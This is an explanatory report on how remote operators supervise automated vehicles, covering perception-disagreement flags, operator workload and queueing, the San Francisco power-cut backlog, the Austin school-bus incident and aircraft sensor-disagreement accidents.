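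The experiment by Dixon and colleagues only partly agrees with the figure. Taken together, the two groups with a 60% reliable aid did worse than the group without one. But on the gauge task, the group whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group in accuracy or speed. Two aids with the same reliability had different effects, so a reliability percentage alone is not enough to predict how an aid will affect performance.

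The reliability percentage also depends on how common errors are. The students' gauge failed in half of all trials, whereas the invented example for the flag had one error per 1,000 checks. At that rate, a light that was always green would be right in 99.9% of checks but would never catch an error. The flag in that example is right in 99% of checks, far above the 70% level, even though most of its red flags are false alarms.

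The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested on recorded driving was right in about 55% of all frames when set to catch 80% of the frames with errors. By the 70% figure alone, operators would be better off without it, but whether an aid helps also depends on how well people do unaided. The unaided students were right about 94% of the time, so an aid with 60% reliability had little to offer them. An operator looking at a compressed night-time picture may do much worse and could benefit from a weaker aid. Flags therefore need to be tested with operators rather than accepted or rejected on the 70% figure alone.

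### What a red flag refers to

Suppose an operator takes red to mean "obstacle" and sees on the video a parked van near the vehicle's path. The van seems to explain the flag, so the operator stops looking. But the flag was for a pedestrian next to the van whom only the LiDAR-based system had detected. If the street looks empty, an operator with the same belief concludes that the flag is a false alarm and releases the vehicle, although one system may have detected something that a poor picture doesn't show.

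*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* names two tendencies that would encourage these mistakes. Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first piece of information, and confirmation bias is preferring information that supports what one already assumes. The review does not measure how often either misleads remote operators. The closest figure is from the students, who reported a failure after 35% of false alarms even though the gauge showed no failure. However, their alarm had only one meaning, so they could not have confused a disagreement with an obstacle.

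Operators may also think the flag refers to a single object, such as a person at the kerb. The flag applies only to the region of interest as a whole, so a green flag does not show that the software has recognised that person.

One experiment suggests that people find it hard to judge separately how far to trust each part of a system. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, one more reliable than the other, but participants tended to treat the two aids as one system. On the Clausthal screen, false red flags could therefore reduce an operator's trust in the camera check next to them, even if that check works well. The experiment is weaker evidence about single objects, because it involved two aids rather than one signal that people applied too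 broadly.

### Objects without a box

Marking some objects on a screen can draw attention away from the others. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked 16 people, half of them from the military, to search hilly terrain for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines in a virtual-reality room with a 270-degree view. For half of the targets, an arrow showed the direction and became a sighting mark once the target was in view. Sometimes the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which participants had to report before anything else.

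The arrows helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the nuclear device, the most important object in the scene. People detected the device more often when the mark lay directly over the target than when it stayed in a fixed place on the display. Boxes on video also lie over the objects, so they may draw less attention away from the rest of the scene than a separate list of detections would.

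In her later thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) again found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the size of the effect depended on how reliable the cues were. In more recent tests of headset cues, the effect appeared only as a trend. It is also uncertain how well a hidden nuclear device represents a child on a street, because operators know that children may appear. In the 1998 experiment, expected targets were easier to find, whatever their priority.

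The error would still be among the most serious in a control centre, because the vehicle may not stop for a child its software has missed. Researchers could test for it by leaving one hazard unmarked on a display like Graf's.

### Missing and outdated signals

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, compares two different problems, wrong advice and missing advice. People worked repeatedly with a decision aid that functioned correctly until it failed for the first time, giving either incorrect advice or none. The paper links incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, because someone who has stopped following the underlying data has little basis for a decision when the aid gives no advice. A black flag resembles missing advice only if the operator notices that it is black.

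Kalamkar and colleagues found that people supervising vehicles remotely miss such signals, in tests of alerts that included frozen video. Several participants in the Scania simulator missed alerts even though each one came with a sound and appeared in three places on the screen, and one copy stayed there until the participant acknowledged or cleared it. These results show that people can overlook a signal, but they don't show what people would conclude from a black flag they had seen.

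Some problems produced no alert. In the Scania test, roadworks slowed the trucks, and the only sign was a growing delay in the vehicle list. Participants found the cause harder to work out than in events where the system showed what was wrong. They also rated the event as slightly more demanding than most others, although the differences between events were not statistically significant.

Operators can also misread a working camera picture if they lose track of what it shows. Yanco and Drury (2004) describe an operator at a robot rescue competition who turned his robot's camera to examine something and forgot to turn it back. He thought the camera was facing forwards, but it was pointing 90 degrees to the left, and he drove the robot into the crowd. This is a single case, so it isn't evidence of how often such mistakes happen. An old flag could mislead operators in a similar way, since a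 green result may have been correct ten seconds ago but an operator could mistake it for a current one.

### Situation awareness at a distance

A remote operator has less information for checking a warning than a driver in the vehicle. Camera images give weaker depth cues than a direct view because they have lower image quality and less motion parallax (nearby objects appearing to shift more than distant ones as the viewer moves). The operator cannot feel the vehicle brake or slip, and may hear little or nothing of the street. A wrong warning could therefore influence a remote operator more than a driver, though this is an inference. Working remotely also has advantages, since the operator may have views to every side and sensor data that no driver could see.

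The operator also joins partway through the scene and needs time to catch up. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. Participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. Waymo reports that its operators answer requests within seconds on average. Operators can probably answer many requests, such as whether an object is a plastic bag, with much less than a full picture of the traffic. But when releasing the vehicle depends on who is about to step into the road, an operator who answers within seconds may be relying on the display's summary of a scene they don't yet understand.

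Operators can understand a request for help much faster when the vehicle gives a reason. Scholtz and colleagues (2004) ran field trials in which semi-autonomous vehicles crossed several kinds of terrain and asked a remote operator for help. Operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not give a cause. Some of the difference may be due to the problems themselves, since a vehicle is more likely to find no cause when the situation is complicated. An operator who sees a red flag without further detail is in a similar position to those who were given no cause. Under pressure to clear a blocked lane, the operator may settle for the most obvious explanation instead of taking two or three minutes to find the cause.

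Distance may also change how serious the decision feels. Remote drivers have compared the work to a game, and they are in no danger themselves if the vehicle crashes. It is unknown whether this makes them more willing to accept a doubtful green flag.

Long periods without problems could make operators check even less. Some Scania participants said they were bored after an hour and a half. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a driving study from 2025, cites evidence that people supervising a car that steers itself look less often at safety-critical areas. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, from 2026, describes how people supervising systems that very rarely fail can have trouble finding the source of a problem. These findings apply most directly to remote monitoring. In remote assistance, the request gets the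 operator's attention, so the greater risk is that the operator looks at the screen but checks too little before answering.

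## How many vehicles can one operator watch?

How many vehicles one operator can look after depends on the task, so no single ratio suits every control centre. Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each operator on duty, but those operators answer requests rather than monitor vehicles continuously. An operator with one stopped vehicle can take half a minute to compare the video with the detected objects, but may not have that time when several vehicles are waiting.

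### Watching, driving and answering

Continuous monitoring allows the fewest vehicles if the operator is supposed to prevent collisions. Suppose an operator looks at the video from each of ten moving vehicles for 3 seconds in turn, so a full round takes 30 seconds. One vehicle, driving at 8 m/s, has failed to detect a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and will reach her in 5 seconds. The chance that the operator looks at that vehicle at all during those 5 seconds is

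(5 + 3) / 30 ≈ 27%

With four vehicles, the chance is 67%. Even then, the operator may look too late to notice her and stop the vehicle. A 30-second round is adequate for slower problems, such as a low battery or a late delivery.

The calculation also assumes that the operator never stops paying attention. In the study by Kalamkar and colleagues, however, people monitoring four vehicles missed alerts, and some participants in the Scania truck simulator grew bored. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) connect this boredom with what Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, that people have little to do when everything works and find it hard to stay alert. They conclude that control centres cannot expect operators to remain vigilant for long periods and need alarms to draw their attention back to a problem.

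Remote driving takes an operator's full attention. If someone monitoring ten vehicles starts driving one, nobody is watching the other nine unless a colleague takes over. The fleet can still be much larger than the staff if vehicles rarely need remote driving and can wait safely for an operator.

Remote assistance allows the most vehicles per operator, because a vehicle takes up an operator's time only when it sends a request. The limit depends on how often vehicles send requests and how long each request takes to handle.

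### Adding up the load

The share of an operator's time that requests take up is

load = requests per vehicle-hour × vehicles × handling time in hours

If each vehicle sends one genuine request an hour and the operator needs 30 seconds to handle each one, twenty vehicles take up 10 minutes of the operator's time every hour, a load of 17%.

Suppose the control centre also asks the operator to review every red consistency flag, and each vehicle produces three false ones an hour. At ten checks a second, that is only one false alarm in 12,000 checks. If each flag also takes 30 seconds to review, the same 20 vehicles take up 40 minutes of the operator's time every hour, including 30 minutes on false alarms.

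Requests do not arrive at convenient intervals, so some have to wait even when the operator has time to spare overall. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait for one operator:

average wait = handling time × load / (1 − load)

It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, and that handling times vary widely around their average. The table shows its results for the invented example.

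| Vehicles | Load, requests only | Average wait | Load with false flags | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 3 s | 33% | 15 s |
| 20 | 17% | 6 s | 67% | 60 s |
| 25 | 21% | 8 s | 83% | 150 s |
| 30 | 25% | 10 s | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 20 to 25 vehicles increases the load by a quarter but makes the average wait two and a half times as long. With 25 vehicles, one that is blocking a lane would wait two and a half minutes on average before anyone looked at it, even though operators would be busy for only 83% of the hour. A manager who sees that percentage might think there is still room for more vehicles.

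The result depends heavily on handling time. In trials by Scholtz and colleagues, operators needed 162 seconds to understand an unexplained problem. If each request took that long, 20 genuine requests an hour would produce a load of 90%, even with no false flags. Hurrying operators would lower the load but give them less time to understand the scene.

Sharing requests among operators shortens the wait. If ten operators jointly serve 200 vehicles, each is still busy 67% of the time, but the average wait falls from 60 seconds to less than 2 because somebody is usually free. Waymo's general pool has this advantage.

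Pooling works well only while vehicles have problems at different times. Suppose 100 of the 200 vehicles send an extra request at the same moment. Ten operators can answer 20 requests a minute, so the last of the 100 waits about five minutes. Ordinary requests and false flags keep arriving at 13 a minute, so the backlog takes about 15 minutes to clear. The average load over the hour rises only from 67% to 75%, so the backlog is barely visible in the hourly figure.

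### Experiments with several vehicles

The claim that one person can supervise ten trucks comes from the Scania study. Of the 15 employees who took part, eight worked on automated driving functions, three developed remote operation of heavy vehicles, one worked in the control room of a test facility, and one managed a fleet of ordinary trucks. Six had worked in control centres or helped to develop them. People outside the industry might find the task harder, and employees who develop the technology may be inclined to think it manageable.

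Several participants said they could monitor ten trucks without difficulty if nothing else was happening. They worried about several trucks having problems at once, and asked for alarms ranked by priority so they would know when to drop one task for another. The study did not compare ten trucks with five or twenty, so the figure of ten is some participants' opinion, not a measured limit.

Switching between monitoring, assisting and driving was easier than the researchers had expected, and the workload came from the problems themselves rather than from the switching. This is mildly encouraging for control centres where one person does all three tasks, although the sessions were much shorter than a working shift.

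In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle simultaneous requests for help. Twenty-three people aged 18 to 28, none with expertise in remote control, guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. They received requests from one to four vehicles at once and had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each person used three methods with each number of vehicles, for a total of 12 trials and 30 requests.

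| Method | What the operator does | Workload (20-point scale) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Chooses one of the paths the system suggests | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicks points that the system joins into a path | 8.0 | 65 |
| Trajectory guidance | Draws the path with the mouse | 9.7 | 58 |

Averaged over the three methods, workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Participants also left more requests uncompleted as the number grew, and this increase was steepest when they drew the paths themselves. Vehicles spent the least time waiting for attention when participants chose from suggested paths. So the number of vehicles an operator can assist depends partly on how much of the planning the vehicle can do.

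Colley and colleagues suggest one to three simultaneous requests as an appropriate range, and narrow it further because they say satisfaction peaked at two. The claim about satisfaction seems to be a mistake. Lower scores mean higher satisfaction on the scale as they used it, and two requests scored significantly higher than one, so participants were apparently less satisfied with two.

The experiment was closer to a best case than to a normal shift. Participants were fresh, each trial lasted two minutes, and there was no network delay. At least one of the suggested paths was always suitable, so the fastest method carried little risk of automation bias. In a real control centre, an operator with four vehicles waiting has a strong reason to accept whatever path the vehicle suggests. Neither this study nor the Scania one included false consistency flags, so their effect on how many vehicles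 one operator can watch is still an inference from the load calculation.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which added to congestion.

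According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its vehicles handled them without notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the vehicles' requests for help began to rise far above their usual volume. Vehicles wait until someone answers, so some stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

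Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo points out that some of the stops were due to traffic jams or other drivers, not dark signals.

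SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number of vehicles in the area. After asking the company, The Voice of San Francisco explained that some vehicles had stopped more than once.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stopped vehicle blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that its staff do not keep these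 records to evaluate automated vehicles, and that it is hard to separate the vehicles' effects from those of the power cut. It also thinks many incidents went unreported because staff had more urgent work.

The published numbers can't explain the backlog. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, answering them all would have taken 58 hours. Seventy operators, the number Waymo later gave as typically on duty, would have had 770 working hours between noon and 11 pm, so their average load would have been below 8%. Even if all the crossings had happened within one hour, the load would have been 83%. Perhaps answers took much longer, vehicles sent repeated requests, or many operators were busy elsewhere or lacked the right certification. Waymo has not published the number of requests, the response times or the number of operators available that evening. According to SFCTA,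 it also declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles at a hearing in March 2026.

Delays may also have caused more requests. A vehicle waiting for an answer blocks the vehicles behind it, some of which may then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking one another. To clear such a jam, operators may have to release particular vehicles first, which is difficult if they receive each request as a separate case. The queueing formula assumes that waiting vehicles do not cause new requests, so it would underestimate this kind of peak.

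Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the event shows the need to regulate remote assistance. Koopman's description fits the timeline, but the software was part of the problem because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and still used them with a much larger fleet. A request from one vehicle is easy to handle, but a power cut can cause hundreds of vehicles to send them.

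Waymo's changes mostly address the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives vehicles more context, so fewer of them need to request help. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo told the hearing that it can add operators as demand grows and had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many people it had added.

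Consistency flags could produce a similar peak. Fog over a city might make camera and LiDAR readings conflict in hundreds of vehicles within minutes. If every red flag triggered a request, operators would have the least time for each vehicle when perception was most likely to be wrong.

### Alarm limits from process plants

Operators at refineries and chemical plants have dealt with too many alarms for decades. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a page by the British regulator HSE about a 1994 accident, lists excessive alarms among the factors that made the operators' response less effective. Investigators of one incident at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

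Three publications now guide the industry: EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, issued the fourth edition of its guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), in November 2024. The usual limits are as follows:

| Situation | Alarm rate for one operator |
|---|---|
| Target in steady operation | No more than 1 every 10 minutes |
| Most an operator can manage as a long-term average | 12 an hour |
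| Target after a major upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes |
| Alarm flood, for example | More than 10 in 10 minutes, until the rate falls below 5 |

Chemical Engineering points out that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They are sensible starting points, but they are not measured limits of human attention.

The limit of 12 an hour is strict for consistency flags. With 20 vehicles, it allows 0.6 flags per vehicle-hour, or one in 60,000 checks at ten checks a second. The three false flags per vehicle-hour in the load example would give the operator 60 an hour, which is five times the limit and close to an alarm flood even on an ordinary day. At the 1% false-alarm rate per check in the earlier example, one vehicle would produce 360 false flags an hour, 30 times the limit for all 20 vehicles. Software could reduce the count by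 treating a run of red results about the same parked car as a single flag.

The limit applies less well to requests for help. Answering requests is a remote assistant's main work, whereas a plant operator handles alarms while also running the plant. An assistant who needs 30 seconds per request could answer 12 an hour and be idle for 54 minutes. But the assistant may see a different street with every request, while a plant operator already knows the plant. The 12-an-hour limit therefore suits flags that interrupt someone who is monitoring. Handling time and the longest acceptable wait are better guides to staffing for requests.

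The industry's definition of an alarm may be more useful than its numbers. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. Most red flags from a moving vehicle would not meet this definition, because the vehicle can slow down or stop by itself and the disagreement may be over before anyone finds the right video.

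## What have real incidents shown?

On 12 January 2026, a remote operator in Michigan gave a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the robotaxi drove past a school bus that was picking up children. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It is the main public record of the event, and its details may still change.

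### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am, the westbound bus stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. East Oltorf Street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

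The empty robotaxi was approaching the school bus from the opposite direction, in the left through lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the robotaxi. The robotaxi sent the control centre a prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the robotaxi's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

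Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi to send its request. The NTSB gives no reason for the request, and it is unclear whether all three cars had passed before the robotaxi sent it.

The preliminary report contains the exact question and answer, but very little about the working conditions of the person who answered.

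| | In the preliminary report | Not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Its wording | Whether a suggested answer or a highlighted object came with it |
| Agent's view | Nothing | Which cameras the agent could see, whether the picture was live, and whether it showed the lights and stop arms |
| Time | About 7:55 am for the whole event | The times of the request and the reply, and how long the agent looked |
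| Agent | Location | Training, workload and other open requests |
| Answer | "No" | Whether the agent could answer "unsure" or consult a colleague |
| Vehicle | It drove on after the answer | Its own estimate of whether the signals were active |

Waymo's general figures for response time and delay do not fill these gaps, because they do not describe this request. Details such as whether the picture was live could matter a great deal. A still image taken between flashes can make a flashing light look off, although it would still show an extended stop arm if the angle and resolution were good enough.

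The NTSB's page still had only the preliminary account in September 2026, and no final report appears to have followed by early November. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which points to early 2027. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) claims too much, because investigators have reported a wrong answer but have not determined the probable cause.

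The investigation also covers an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), investigators are also looking into one on 25 March. The preliminary report does not mention a remote agent in the incident of 14 January.

### What the wrong answer shows

The Austin event is direct evidence that a remote operator can answer a simple factual question incorrectly and that the vehicle may then act on that answer. It cannot be used to judge consistency flags, because the NTSB does not report that the agent's screen showed one or any other perception status.

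A flag like the one from Clausthal would probably not have helped, because its software does not check whether a bus's lamps are flashing. If the camera-based and LiDAR-based systems had both listed a bus of the right size in the right place, the flag would have been green whether or not the bus was loading children. The robotaxi had stopped and sent a query about a school bus, so it had probably detected the bus but had not established what the bus's signals required it to do.

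The question combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Nobody outside the investigation knows which the agent meant, or whether the agent pressed the wrong button.

The agent's wrong "No" sent the robotaxi past a bus with children boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting. By answering a question about the bus, the agent was in effect releasing a stopped vehicle, but the prompt did not mention this.

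The driving system's final check on an operator's advice did not prevent the violation. In the companies' examples, the system checks for obstacles in the vehicle's path. A bus on the other side of the street does not block the path, so this kind of check may do little to stop a vehicle from breaking a traffic rule on an operator's advice. The vehicle could still have braked for a child it detected on the road.

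The published facts do not support automation bias as an explanation for the mistake, since there is no report that the software suggested an answer. The traffic may have misled the agent. Four human drivers passed the bus before the agent replied, and someone who saw them on the video might have concluded that the bus was not loading. This is speculation, because the investigators have not yet published what the agent saw.

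The event does not show how often such mistakes happen either. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its vehicles safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, but the company has not published how many of them lead to a request. If there were 5,000 encounters a week, one in ten led to a request, and operators got one answer in 200 wrong, there would be two or three wrong answers a week. If only one encounter in a thousand led to a request, the same operators would give a wrong answer about once every 40 weeks.

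### A recall for a different fault

Before the agent's mistake, Waymo had already recalled its software because of how its vehicles behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a fault in how the vehicles decided to move. Waymo designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software could determine that a robotaxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The robotaxi would then drive on to make room while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

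The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and it knew of 12 citations for this behaviour. According to the filing, nobody was hit, and the sensors and software for detecting people remained fully functional.

This fault apparently did not involve a detection error. Two perception systems could have detected the bus correctly and agreed with each other while the vehicle made the wrong decision about it, so an operator watching only a consistency flag would have had no warning.

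The correction also could not prevent the 12 January incident, because software that keeps a vehicle waiting for a school bus is of little use if an operator tells the vehicle there is no reason to wait.

The regulator is now examining whether the recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November, because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the correction was complete. The inquiry is meant to find the causes of these later incidents. The article does not give the number that involved a remote operator.

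Waymo responded briefly to the NTSB's account, saying publicly that it appreciated the Board's work, according to Shepardson. In January, Peña had told CBS News that there had been no collisions and that he was confident the vehicles performed better around school buses than human drivers. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes a newer statement in which Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

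A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a measured rate of violations per encounter. Police can issue a citation only if someone notices the violation, and robotaxis encounter fewer school buses in summer, when American schools are closed for much of the season. Philip Koopman points out that many reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, reports depend on people who happen to see a robotaxi pass a bus.

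In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed attempts to fix the problem and asks when a company should take its vehicles off the road. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off students, but Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the vehicles or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

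Koopman estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations may be ten times worse than that of human drivers, which contradicts Peña. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and Waymo has not published the data that would settle the question. He wrote before the NTSB disclosed the agent's answer, so his criticism concerns Waymo's software and its decision to keep operating, not the work of its control centre.

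A commentator quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* was more favourable to the company. He had looked into the Austin cases and thought Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. He also said that the company can correct an error across the whole fleet, so the vehicles should not repeat it. The November inquiry casts doubt on this, at least for school buses.

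### When the operator acts after the crash

A remote operator can appear in an accident report without having contributed to the accident. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the vehicle had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact. The child reported minor injuries. After the collision, a remote agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb.

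In Santa Monica, the agent's reported actions were part of the response to a crash, while in Austin the agent answered before the violation. Official crash records may contain other cases like Austin, but one event is not enough to estimate how common they are. A rate is impossible to calculate because the companies refuse to publish how often operators intervene.

### The alert that was missing from the Boeing 737 MAX

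Airliners have long carried alerts for disagreeing sensors, and official investigators have published final reports on accidents in which the sensors failed. Two of these accidents involved the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle by turning with the airflow.

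The Boeing 737 MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on Lion Air Flight 610 by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains when the aircraft should display three disagreement alerts.

| Alert | Difference between left and right | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| IAS DISAGREE (airspeed) | More than 5 knots | More than 5 seconds |
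| ALT DISAGREE (altitude) | More than 200 feet | More than 5 seconds |
| AOA DISAGREE (angle of attack) | 10 degrees or more | 10 seconds |

On most 737 MAX aircraft, the third alert did not work. Boeing had intended it as a standard feature, but the delivered software activated it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The company regarded the alert as supplementary information, and the procedure for it required no action from pilots.

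On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar installed a miscalibrated replacement sensor on the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the airspeed and altitude alerts appeared. The crew reported them and a warning light for the system that adjusts the feel of the controls. An engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the left air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and ran tests. The aircraft passed, and he released it for the next flight.

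ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that that flight crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The faulty sensor supplied data to MCAS, an automatic function that can push the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack is high. MCAS used only one of the two sensors. According to World of Aviation, the investigators' report lists this reliance on a single sensor and the missing alert among the contributing factors.

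The two alerts that worked were accurate but led the engineer to the wrong parts. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so one bad vane made all three values suspect. The engineer worked on the symptoms the crew had reported. KNKT found that the missing alert contributed to why he could not correct the fault. A remote operator who sees an unexplained red flag could have a similar problem.

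It is much less certain that the alert would have helped the pilots on the last flight, because they had no procedure for acting on it. The investigators' finding is clearer for maintenance, where there was time to look for the cause.

The case also shows why people need to know whether a check is active. On aircraft without the optional indicator, the software could not display the AOA DISAGREE message, so its absence did not mean that the sensors agreed. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensors differed by enough, and for long enough, to trigger the alert, but the message did not appear.

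After the accident, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree. A wrong reading can now activate it only once, and pilots can override it with the control column. Because the sensor comparison now limits the automation directly, safety depends less on a pilot noticing a message. But the comparison cannot protect against two sensors that give the same wrong value.

### Two frozen sensors on Flight 888T

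Two sensors agreed in this way on an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany. The aircraft crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, on 27 November 2008 during a check flight before its return to Air New Zealand, killing all seven people on board. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage*, in 2010.

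Before the flight, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at altitude, according to AINonline's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010). *Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) cites the French report's figures of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees for the frozen readings. The two blocked sensors therefore agreed to within half a degree, and the difference would have been far too small to trigger an alert under Boeing's 10-degree threshold.

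The A320 normally limits its angle of attack automatically to prevent a stall. The crew slowed the aircraft to show this protection working. In *Hands across the sea*, a conference paper, the French investigators emphasise that the pilots were "demonstrating - rather than checking" it. The protection did not activate at the expected speed, but the crew kept slowing down, and the aircraft stalled at low altitude. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* attributes the loss of protection to the two blocked sensors.

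The aircraft's third sensor was not blocked and was presumably correct. The loss of protection does not by itself prove that the computers rejected its reading because the other two outvoted it. Suppose the true angle had risen to 12 degrees, giving readings of 3.8, 4.2 and 12. A majority vote would reject the 12, while software that uses the middle value would take 4.2 without rejecting any sensor. Both methods would leave the protection inactive. Software that used the highest reading would have reacted to the 12, but it would also react whenever a single sensor wrongly read too high.

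It is confirmed that two sensors agreed on a wrong reading in the accident, but the rejection of a correct third sensor is still an inference. For perception, both methods raise the same concern as the earlier example of majority voting.

The pilots had other evidence, but AINonline reports that they missed inconsistent speed indications and a change in how the computers were handling the controls. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that they did not know the sensors were blocked and lacked training and experience in check flights. A precalculated speed limit for abandoning the test would have given them a reference that did not depend on the frozen sensors. A remote operator's video can serve a similar purpose if the operator examines it before checking the flag for confirmation.

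### Where the comparison with road vehicles fails

A road vehicle can usually stop when its sensors disagree, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Boeing could deactivate MCAS when the sensors differ because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Switching off a car's automatic braking when its camera and LiDAR disagree could be disastrous, so the Clausthal car makes an emergency stop instead.

The aircraft checks also compared readings of a single angle from several sensors of the same kind, while a perception check compares lists of many objects from sensors that work in different ways. Camera and LiDAR are less likely to fail from the same cause than two identical vanes exposed to the same water, but their lists can differ in many more harmless ways. An aircraft alert can therefore be much easier to interpret than a red consistency flag.

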